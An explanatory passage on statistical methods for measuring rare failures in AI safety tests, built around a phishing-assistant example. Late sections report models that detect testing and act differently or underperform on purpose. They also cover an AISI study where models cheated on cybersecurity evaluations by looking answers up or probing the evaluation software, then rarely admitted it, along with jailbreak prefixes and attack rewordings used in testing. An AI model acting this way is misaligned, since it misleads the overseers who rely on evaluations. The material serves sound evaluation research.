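Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. In a basic version for the phishing test, assistant a fails on prompt i with probability pₐᵢ, where

logit(pₐᵢ) = θₐ + bᵢ, and bᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

The logit is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of failure. It maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the real numbers, so any sum of the terms on the right corresponds to a valid probability. A failure probability of 2% corresponds to about −3.9, and 50% to 0.

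θₐ is the assistant's general tendency to fail. It is a fixed effect, which means that the team wants to know its value for these particular assistants. bᵢ is how much more or less likely prompt i is to cause a failure than a typical prompt. It is a random effect, because the team regards the 200 prompts as a sample and mainly wants to know how much such prompts vary. τ² measures that variation. The word "mixed" refers to having both kinds of effect, and "generalized" to using a link such as the logit for outcomes that aren't normally distributed.

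Each verdict is then a 0 or 1 drawn with probability pₐᵢ, which accounts for chance variation in individual responses. A team that also compares settings can add a fixed effect for each setting. It can add another random effect for each combination of assistant and prompt, because some prompts are hard for only one assistant.

To get the failure rate for prompts in general, the team has to average the probability over all values of bᵢ, not just convert θₐ back into a percentage. If a typical prompt fails 2% of the time and τ = 2, the average over all prompts is about 7%, because the worst prompts raise it.

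Keller and colleagues applied their approach to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the approach with two simpler calculations. The most common one divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were too wide because they included uncertainty from sampling the questions, which is irrelevant to accuracy on a fixed benchmark. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid. Running each question more times narrowed these intervals, and the GLMM narrowed them further but required more assumptions.

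The statistical model also showed differences that the average scores did not. The 22 language models scored about 83% on average on two tasks, one with questions about simple tables and one about logical arguments. Their answers to any given question were more consistent on the tables than on the arguments, but their results varied more from question to question. Question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

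All three benchmarks measure capability rather than safety, but the distinctions between a fixed set and a population, and between variation within and between prompts, apply equally to safety tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) has already fitted statistical models with a random effect for each prompt to safety benchmarks.

The gain in precision may not carry over to safety tests. The basic model assumes that prompt effects follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit when 4 prompts always fail and 196 never do. With so few failing prompts, the estimate of τ depends heavily on that assumption. It is also harder to justify treating the prompts as a random sample from a "population of similar questions" in a safety test, because an attacker looks for the worst prompts.

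### Small groups and partial pooling

Hierarchical models extend the same idea to nested groups, such as prompts within topics and topics within domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute. It combines the data with a prior, a stated starting belief about each quantity, to produce a range of plausible values. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for tests with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when each run of an AI agent is expensive.

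The method uses partial pooling. If the phishing test includes only five prompts in Welsh and one of them fails, the raw rate is 20%. Partial pooling moves that estimate towards the rate for other languages, but moves it less if there are more Welsh prompts or if languages differ widely. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested the approach on an agent benchmark. The partially pooled estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups.

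If only a few prompts cover a language, pooling may make the assistant's safety in that language look almost normal when it is really much worse. The team should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and collect more prompts wherever the two differ a lot.

### Intervals for low rates and small tests

Miller's article did much to bring error bars into language model testing. Miller, who had large tests in mind, recommended the normal approximation, in which a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

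*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed how confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem fail in small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower in smaller tests. The interval can also extend below zero, and it has no width when a test finds no failures, so that case needs a different method for calculating bounds.

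Low rates make the problem worse. With 200 independent prompts and a true failure rate of 2%, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 91% of the time. When it misses, its upper limit is usually below the true rate, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a simple Bayesian one. With x failures among n independent prompts, p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

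[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 failing prompts out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, while the normal interval runs from 0.1% to 3.9%. The normal interval would therefore reassure a reader that the rate is below 4%, but the Wilson interval would not. Wilson's coverage here is about 93%, still slightly short of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than it needs to be. The extra width is probably acceptable when the claim is that a product is safe.

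The Wilson formula needs one yes-or-no result per independent prompt. If prompts fail only some of the time, dividing the number of responses by the design effect and using the result as n is a reasonable approximation. For the assistant with 40 prompts that fail 10% of the time, this reduces n from 2,000 responses to about 1,150 and gives an interval of 1.3% to 3.0%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with groups of related questions, even intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

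Many teams use the bootstrap, which redraws the existing results at random thousands of times to see how much the average changes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises strongly against it for fewer than 100 items, after simulations in which it understated the uncertainty in nearly every case. Arawjo also favours the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results and reports no statistics below 15 items.

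*Membrane* (2026), which tests a safeguard for AI agents, reports uncertainty well. It gives a Wilson interval for every result on its 320 harmful prompts, at most 5.4 percentage points either side, and reports the variation between its three runs separately. Pooling the runs would have made the sample look three times as large, even though each run used the same prompts.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

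Suppose the company updates the assistant and sends each of the 200 prompts once to both versions. The old version fails on 14 prompts (7%) and the new one on 6 (3%). If the team treats these as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 8.3, so the update might have made no difference.

That calculation doesn't account for both versions being tested on the same prompts. Suppose both versions failed on 5 prompts, only the old one failed on 9, and only the new one failed on 1. The 185 prompts that both handled properly and the 5 that both failed don't show which is better. The team should look at the 10 prompts on which the versions differed, where the new version did better on 9 and the old one on 1.

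McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. Arawjo recommends its "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, because the standard version is too conservative. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.01. For the interval, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method, which adds one imaginary prompt to each of the two groups where the results disagree, then applies the usual formula. The interval is 0.6 to 7.3 points, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. In Arawjo's simulations, this method was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired results.

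If the team collects several responses per prompt, it calculates the difference between the two versions' failure rates on each prompt and analyses those 200 differences. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both versions, so it helps little if the two versions fail on quite different prompts.

### A power calculation

Before the test, the team can work out how many prompts it needs. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

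n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and K is the number of responses per prompt. σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-prompt variances of the two versions, and ω² is the variance of their true difference across prompts. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

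Say the company hopes to halve the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so δ = 0.01. Suppose that one prompt in five is risky, and that the old version fails on those prompts 10% of the time and the new one 5%. Then ω² = 0.0004, σ_A² = 0.018 and σ_B² = 0.0095. The team needs about 2,190 prompts with one response per prompt, or about 250 with ten responses per prompt.

If instead the old version always fails on 2% of prompts and the new one always fails on half of those, both within-prompt variances are zero and ω² = 0.0099. The team then needs about 780 prompts, however many responses it collects for each. Its current 200 would be far too few, because the two versions would differ on only two prompts on average. Even if the new version never failed, the old one would fail on just 4 prompts, giving a mid-p value of 0.06.

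The team won't know in advance which case applies, so it should run a pilot or use the logs from an earlier test. The formula also relies on the normal approximation, so simulating the planned test is safer when the formula implies only a handful of failures.

In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a paired variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. The advice is still sensible for exam-style tests, but tests for rare failures can need far more prompts or fewer, as the phishing figures show.

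### More prompts or more responses

For a claim about prompts in general, the variance of the failure rate is

(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance/m)/n

More prompts reduce both parts, while more responses per prompt reduce only the within-prompt part. If the team can afford a fixed number of responses and prompts cost nothing, it should send each prompt once and use as many prompts as possible. In Messing's simulation with MMLU, a set of exam questions, asking every question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used a pilot to divide the same budget.

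But good prompts do cost something, especially if experts write them. If a new prompt costs as much as c responses, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of responses per prompt:

m = √(c × within-prompt variance/between-prompt variance)

For the assistant with 40 partly failing prompts, the variance is 0.018 within prompts and 0.0016 between prompts. If a prompt costs as much as 20 responses, the best number of responses per prompt, m, is 15. The best m is 1 if each prompt either always fails or never fails.

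When the claim concerns a fixed set of prompts, collecting more responses per prompt is also the only way to reduce uncertainty. An any-of-10 rate needs at least ten responses per prompt unless the team extrapolates. More responses also help identify which prompts are risky. On one of Larsen's models, a single response matched the prompt's overall verdict 92.5% of the time.

Using more prompts or responses will not make up for a poor judge. Messing had three models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark, AILuminate, and estimated that differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while differences between repeated judgments accounted for less than 0.5%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise concludes that more test items cannot reduce the part of the error caused by judges favouring particular systems.

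### When a test makes many comparisons

If a team compares two equally safe assistants in 20 harm categories, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The team could then mistakenly report that one assistant is worse at, for example, refusing requests about weapons.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. It is safe but can miss real differences, particularly when the comparisons use the same prompts and their errors therefore tend to be correlated. Arawjo recommends the slightly less strict Šidák correction for intervals. For p-values, the recommendation is Shaffer's procedure, or the Romano–Wolf procedure if there are at least 30 items. Romano–Wolf uses resampling to account for how closely the comparisons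 are related.

Dunnett's test suits a team that compares several models with one baseline but not with each other. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it to compare models' yes-or-no answers about 200 research papers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms among the differences that a team reports, but limits their expected share. That is reasonable for screening, when someone will follow up every reported difference with a larger test. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applied it to the main comparisons and labelled the rest exploratory. The phishing team should decide which comparisons are the main ones before it sees any results, because otherwise it can shrink the correction by leaving out those that showed no clear difference.

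## Bounding failures too rare to observe

Suppose the company updates the phishing assistant again, and the next test finds no failures. The measured failure rate is 0% and the normal interval has no width, but the assistant may still fail sometimes. The team needs to know how high the true failure rate could be even though the test found no failures.

### No failures in 2,000 trials

If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

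(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 2,000 trials, the upper bound is about 0.15%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean independent trials needed | Failures a day the claim still allows, at a million such requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
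| Below 0.15% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. But an assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass the 2,000-trial test 82% of the time. If the test for the last row finds one failure, the team needs about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to establish the same bound.

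Some papers use a different constant. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the bound, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error and n is the number of trials. For 2,000 trials without a failure, this gives an upper bound of 0.18% on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

For a claim about phishing requests in general, 2,000 independent trials means 2,000 different prompts with one response each, but the team has 200 prompts with 10 responses each. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the extra responses add no information, and the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. A test without failures can't show how failures cluster, so unless the team has other evidence, it can't rule this case out and should report 1.5%.

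The judge's errors also affect the result. If the judge catches only 90% of real failures, the 0.15% bound rises to about 0.17%, which is tolerable. False alarms are a bigger problem in very large tests. Among three million acceptable responses, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 3,000, and someone would have to read them all to establish that none was a real failure.

### Certificates over a defined distribution

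Statistical certification applies this kind of calculation to a distribution of prompts that the tester has defined exactly. A typical target, from *Lumos* (2025), is that a response to a prompt from some harm-eliciting distribution should be safe with probability at least 0.99. The tester draws prompts independently from that distribution, counts the safe responses, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true probability of a safe response.

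Researchers have used the method to study bias in language models. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that checking whether a model is fair on all inputs is futile, because a few prompts will always produce a biased response. It instead studies how probable bias is on a random set of prompts. The published version, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), bounds the probability of unbiased responses to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Its framework, LLMCert-B, also puts a random prefix before the prompts. These prefixes are random strings, mixtures of hand-written jailbreaks, or slightly altered jailbreaks.

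For the phishing assistant, a certificate might state with 95% confidence that this version, under these settings, fails on at most 0.15% of prompts drawn from distribution D, as scored by this judge. The bound applies to the average failure rate over all of D, including untested prompts, so the assistant may fail much more often on some prompts. As with any confidence bound, 95% confidence means that the procedure would give a correct bound in at least 95% of repeated uses, not that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being correct.

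A certificate can also establish that a system is unsafe. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tested how reliably four open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, choose the right tool when there are distracting alternatives. Its main figure is an upper bound on the probability that the agent behaves *correctly*. If that bound were 40%, the agent would, at the stated confidence, fail at least 60% of the time on those tasks. Each figure pools 1,000 trials, which is plenty to show that failures are frequent, but even 1,000 trials without a failure could only support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

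A safety guarantee for each turn weakens as a conversation gets longer. If the assistant has at least a 99.85% chance of responding safely on every turn, whatever came before, multiplying these chances over 20 turns guarantees only a 97% chance that the whole conversation is safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decay by grouping the states of a conversation into modes, then bounding the chance of staying safe within each mode and when moving between them. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a distribution over whole sequences of queries and bounds the chance of a catastrophic response anywhere in the conversation. With this approach, a test of 2,000 independently drawn conversations with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the chance of failure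 per conversation, however many turns each one has.

A team that tries many filter settings and certifies the best one has to correct for the number it tried. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies a model together with its guardrails, divides the permitted error among the configurations so that the total chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe one stays below the chosen limit. However, more sophisticated statistics can't compensate for a weak system. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a floor for all methods that make no assumption about the data's distribution, and finds that the tasks most in need of a guarantee are the hardest to certify.

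A competent team can produce a certificate today with only a judge and access to the model through an API, the interface through which outside programs send prompts and receive responses. At 500 tokens (word pieces) per response, three million trials would produce 1.5 billion tokens, which would cost $15,000 before judging at an assumed price of $10 per million. The provider may also update the model during the test, or suspend an account that sends three million requests for phishing emails.

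The weakest assumption is usually that D resembles real use. The team can test it against a fresh sample of logged requests. If the certificate allows a failure rate of 0.15%, then 2,000 logged requests should produce at most 3 failures on average, and the chance of 10 or more is at most about 0.1%. Ten failures would therefore be strong evidence that real requests differ from D, that the test judge missed failures, or that the assistant has changed.

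### An attacker who chooses the prompt

Suppose one wording in D always works, and D gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The certificate of 0.15% is still correct, because this wording adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average, but a fraudster who finds the wording will succeed every time.

The certificate also bounds the failure rate for other users, but only weakly. Suppose the bound over D is u, and each prompt is at most w times as likely in a second group of users as under D. That group's failure rate is then at most w × u. If w = 10, the bound rises from 0.15% to 1.5%. Once w reaches 667, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative. The fraudster in the example has w = 10,000. The certificate gives no bound for an attacker whose prompt has zero probability under D.

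Ordinary rewording can make a prompt much more likely to produce a harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked another model to reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to get around safeguards. Many rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was just under one in a million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, it was 19%, about 200,000 times higher.

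Some certificates cover an attacker's choices, within limits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies individual harmful prompts against every edit of a bounded size, such as replacing a few tokens or adding a short suffix. The defence uses a second model to randomly rewrite the prompt, then checks the results for harmful requests. Certifying 50 prompts in every configuration, with a million samples per prompt, took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs. The 99% confidence level applies to each prompt separately, not to all 50 together. The guarantee holds only when the model is used with this defence, and an attacker can escape it by rewriting the whole request.

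### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer with a billion requests a month can't test a billion prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. The measure is the prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no test response failed.

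The method converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is the forecast for the worst of n prompts. The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this scale.

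For the phishing assistant, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the line stays straight, it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 3.07 and then 2.05. The assistant should then fail about 4.6% of the time on the worst of 10,000 prompts, and about 13% of the time on the worst of 100,000.

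Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on Claude models. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of up to 90,000 would be. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would output one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute exactly. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

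The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these misses were small in absolute terms, but they would matter to a developer who wants to know whether a failure will happen once a year or once a day. A more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated p from 100 to 500 responses per query. Its average absolute error was 0.17, and the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

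Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later used real user prompts marked as toxic to test forecasts of the risk that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated this risk for all eleven models tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050. This eightfold extrapolation was far shorter than most in the original study, although the small test set made forecasting harder.

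Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. Luck in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up, and a tail that curves on the chosen scale can push it either way. The most worrying source is a kind of prompt so rare that it never appears in the test. In one of their experiments, prompts with optimized attack strings made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of missing them all, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of including at least one. They point out that no forecaster can predict the scores of rare prompts if the common ones carry little information about them. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast fits, which works well on small models but requires control of the training.

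A team with only API access can run the forecast if the model fails often enough. If the API doesn't return the probabilities of individual tokens, the team has to estimate p by repeated sampling. With 100 responses per prompt, it would rarely see a failure from prompts with p well below 1%. It needs at least ten prompts with some failures to fit the line, so it couldn't extrapolate from a test with no failures. To check the assumptions, the team can use a tenth of its prompts to forecast the worst of the full set, then compare the forecast with the actual worst. That would reveal a curved tail, but not a kind of request that is missing from the whole set. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so the forecast doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

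### Making rare failures common

Angell and colleagues show that testing one response per question can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful questions to five open models and used an automated judge to flag harmful responses. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful response. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. These final figures may be too high, because even very rare false alarms by the judge add up over 10,000 responses.

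To avoid drawing 10,000 responses every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build a deliberately unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. They collect responses from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the real model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a certain response with probability 10% and the real model with probability 0.001%, that response counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Over k responses, the estimate is

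(1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the real and unsafe models, and h(x) is 1 if the judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise. The formula is correct on average for any unsafe version that can produce everything the real model can. A poor choice makes it very noisy, though. If the unsafe version almost never produces one kind of failure, most runs will underestimate the risk with no visible warning.

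The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. But the comparison left out questions on which ordinary sampling had found no failures, so it barely tests the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one question to Phi-4. Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts from the risks of other prompts. They used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the other 70%, only about a twofold extrapolation, and most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of questions in the first group.

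*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the more basic question of whether one can estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear reliably in a limited number of samples. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chat assistant, and random inputs such as strings of Python code. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about 4.3 billion times per type of input. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

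Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare token, with activation extrapolation, which doesn't. The main extrapolation method splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did better, but both beat plain sampling. They remain interested in extrapolation because search must sometimes fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, yet the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

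Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six one-in-ten steps in a row. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their method was more accurate on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. If underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could score better because it tends to overestimate.

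None of these methods works on a model behind an ordinary API, because Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the others need its internal activity or gradients. A developer could use importance sampling on its own model now, and should check the estimates against brute-force sampling on some prompts where failures are just common enough to count. The work on tiny models is still basic research, but it might eventually help with attackers and other unexpected inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input at least some probability. A useful bound on the probability of failure over that distribution would have to be astronomically small, and sampling could never establish it.

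### What has been proved about neural networks

A proof covers even the inputs an attacker would pick. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, engineers could define this property exactly.

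Proofs about transformers, the type of network behind language models, typically concern robustness. Shi, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that small changes to the numerical representation of one or two words could not change the output of certain sentiment classifiers with up to three layers. Others have worked on making such proofs more precise, including Liu, Zhang and Zhao in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a different approach, which uses formal language theory to establish what particular transformer designs can and cannot compute. Neither kind of result comes close to showing that a chat assistant won't help someone commit fraud.

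According to Nazeri and colleagues, existing verification techniques don't carry over to large language models because there are so many possible inputs and outputs, the responses are random, and harmful responses may be very rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens.

For a single prompt, however, we can prove a lower bound on the failure rate. The possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. The failure rate is at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful responses that a search finds. This bound has no sampling error, however the search chooses its branches. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activity to steer the search towards harmful branches. They assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This holds for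 the phishing team's definition, since adding a warning at the end doesn't remove a usable phishing message, but it would fail for a definition that judges the response as a whole.

A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that the assistant is unsafe, but a company that wants to prove safety needs an upper bound. *BEAVER* (2025) computes both. It starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability that a response obeys a given rule and narrows them as it explores the tree, and the bounds are correct whenever it stops. But to prove a failure rate below 1% on one prompt, it has to find responses that obey the rule and whose probabilities add up to more than 99%. This may be feasible for short answers with a strict format, but a long email has so many plausible wordings that the search would probably leave most of the probability unaccounted for. The method also needs the probabilities of possible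 next tokens, which many APIs don't provide or provide only for the top few. If the rule relies on a fallible judge, the proof only limits how often the judge would flag a response, and the actual failure rate may be different.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader role for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their guarantees have three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation rather than a proof that none will occur. The world model need not describe everything, but it should include every potential future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where it simplifies.

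Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. The method deduces consequences from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get sufficiently accurate models and data about the real situation.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling directly, asking what could go wrong and why.

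*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, treats these as the two most substantive critiques. Supporters point out that the proposal doesn't always demand a formal proof, since a procedure that computes a probability bound and converges at a known rate can also count as a verifier. Some also argue that ordinary engineering standards assume a fairly benign environment. They believe only proofs that cover every available line of attack will be enough against powerful AI systems that search for weaknesses.

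The first reply makes the proposal more practical but does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because a probability bound depends on the world model as much as a proof does. The second reply argues that society needs such guarantees, which does not show that they are achievable. For the phishing assistant, the world model would have to predict which messages deceive people, and a better theorem prover would not provide those predictions. Writing the assumptions down still has some value, because critics can then challenge them one by one.

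The approach is more promising for simple components around a model. A team with only API access can't verify the assistant, but it can verify the filter described earlier, which deletes web addresses from the replies. The proof holds however the fraudster words the request. The proof's world model assumes that text outside the filter's definition of an address can't act as a link. If an email program turns an unusually written address that the filter missed into a clickable link, that assumption is false and the proof no longer protects the recipient.

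## Bringing out what the model can and would do

The bounds above apply to the assistant only as the team tested it. If all 2,000 clean responses came from a tester who asked politely and accepted every refusal, they are weak evidence of how the assistant would respond to a fraudster who spent a weekend trying to get past its refusals.

A test with too short a time limit can miss a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would probably have scored 0 out of 12, like the older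 GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. AISI regards even the 12 successes as evidence of only the model's minimum capability.

A model's own behaviour can also make test results too reassuring. Some models detect that they are being tested and act differently, and some do a task worse than they could. Giving a model more time and more attempts won't necessarily reveal either problem.

### Elicitation

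Elicitation is technical work to bring out a model's full behaviour or ability. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice*, which gives outside evaluators guidance on elicitation. The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do. It does not cover red teaming, AI agents or tests of how models tend to behave, but most of its advice on elicitation is useful for those too.

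The phishing team first has to decide whether to test what the model *can* do or what the assistant *would* do. The team needs a version without safeguards to test whether the model can write a message that fools a bank customer, because a refusal would hide the ability. It has to leave the safeguards on if it wants to know whether the public assistant would write one. The Network asks evaluators to record which they chose and why.

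The evaluator then rewrites unclear instructions, adjusts the format and tries different settings, recording each change, its reason and its effect. One important setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Higher effort usually improves results and costs more, so the evaluator should report the setting with the score, along with the number of attempts. A model can also perform worse with one provider than with another, for instance because the first compresses the model's weights. The Network suggests comparing a few trial results with published scores to catch this.

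For tools, the Network refers evaluators to separate guidance on agents, but the same principle applies. If fraudsters can use an assistant that can search the web to find a victim's employer, a test without web search will underestimate what they can get from it.

Elicitation can also inflate scores. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated. Some, for example, looked up answers online or probed the evaluation software. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. If a score jumps after a change of settings, the model may therefore have found a shortcut, and somebody has to read the transcripts to check.

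### Tuning on some prompts and testing on others

Suppose the team tries 20 versions of its instructions on 50 prompts, and every version really has a 10% chance of success on each prompt. The best version will still score about 18.5% on average, because the team has picked the luckiest of 20. The chosen instructions are overfitted to those 50 prompts and that run, and will do worse on new prompts or in a new run.

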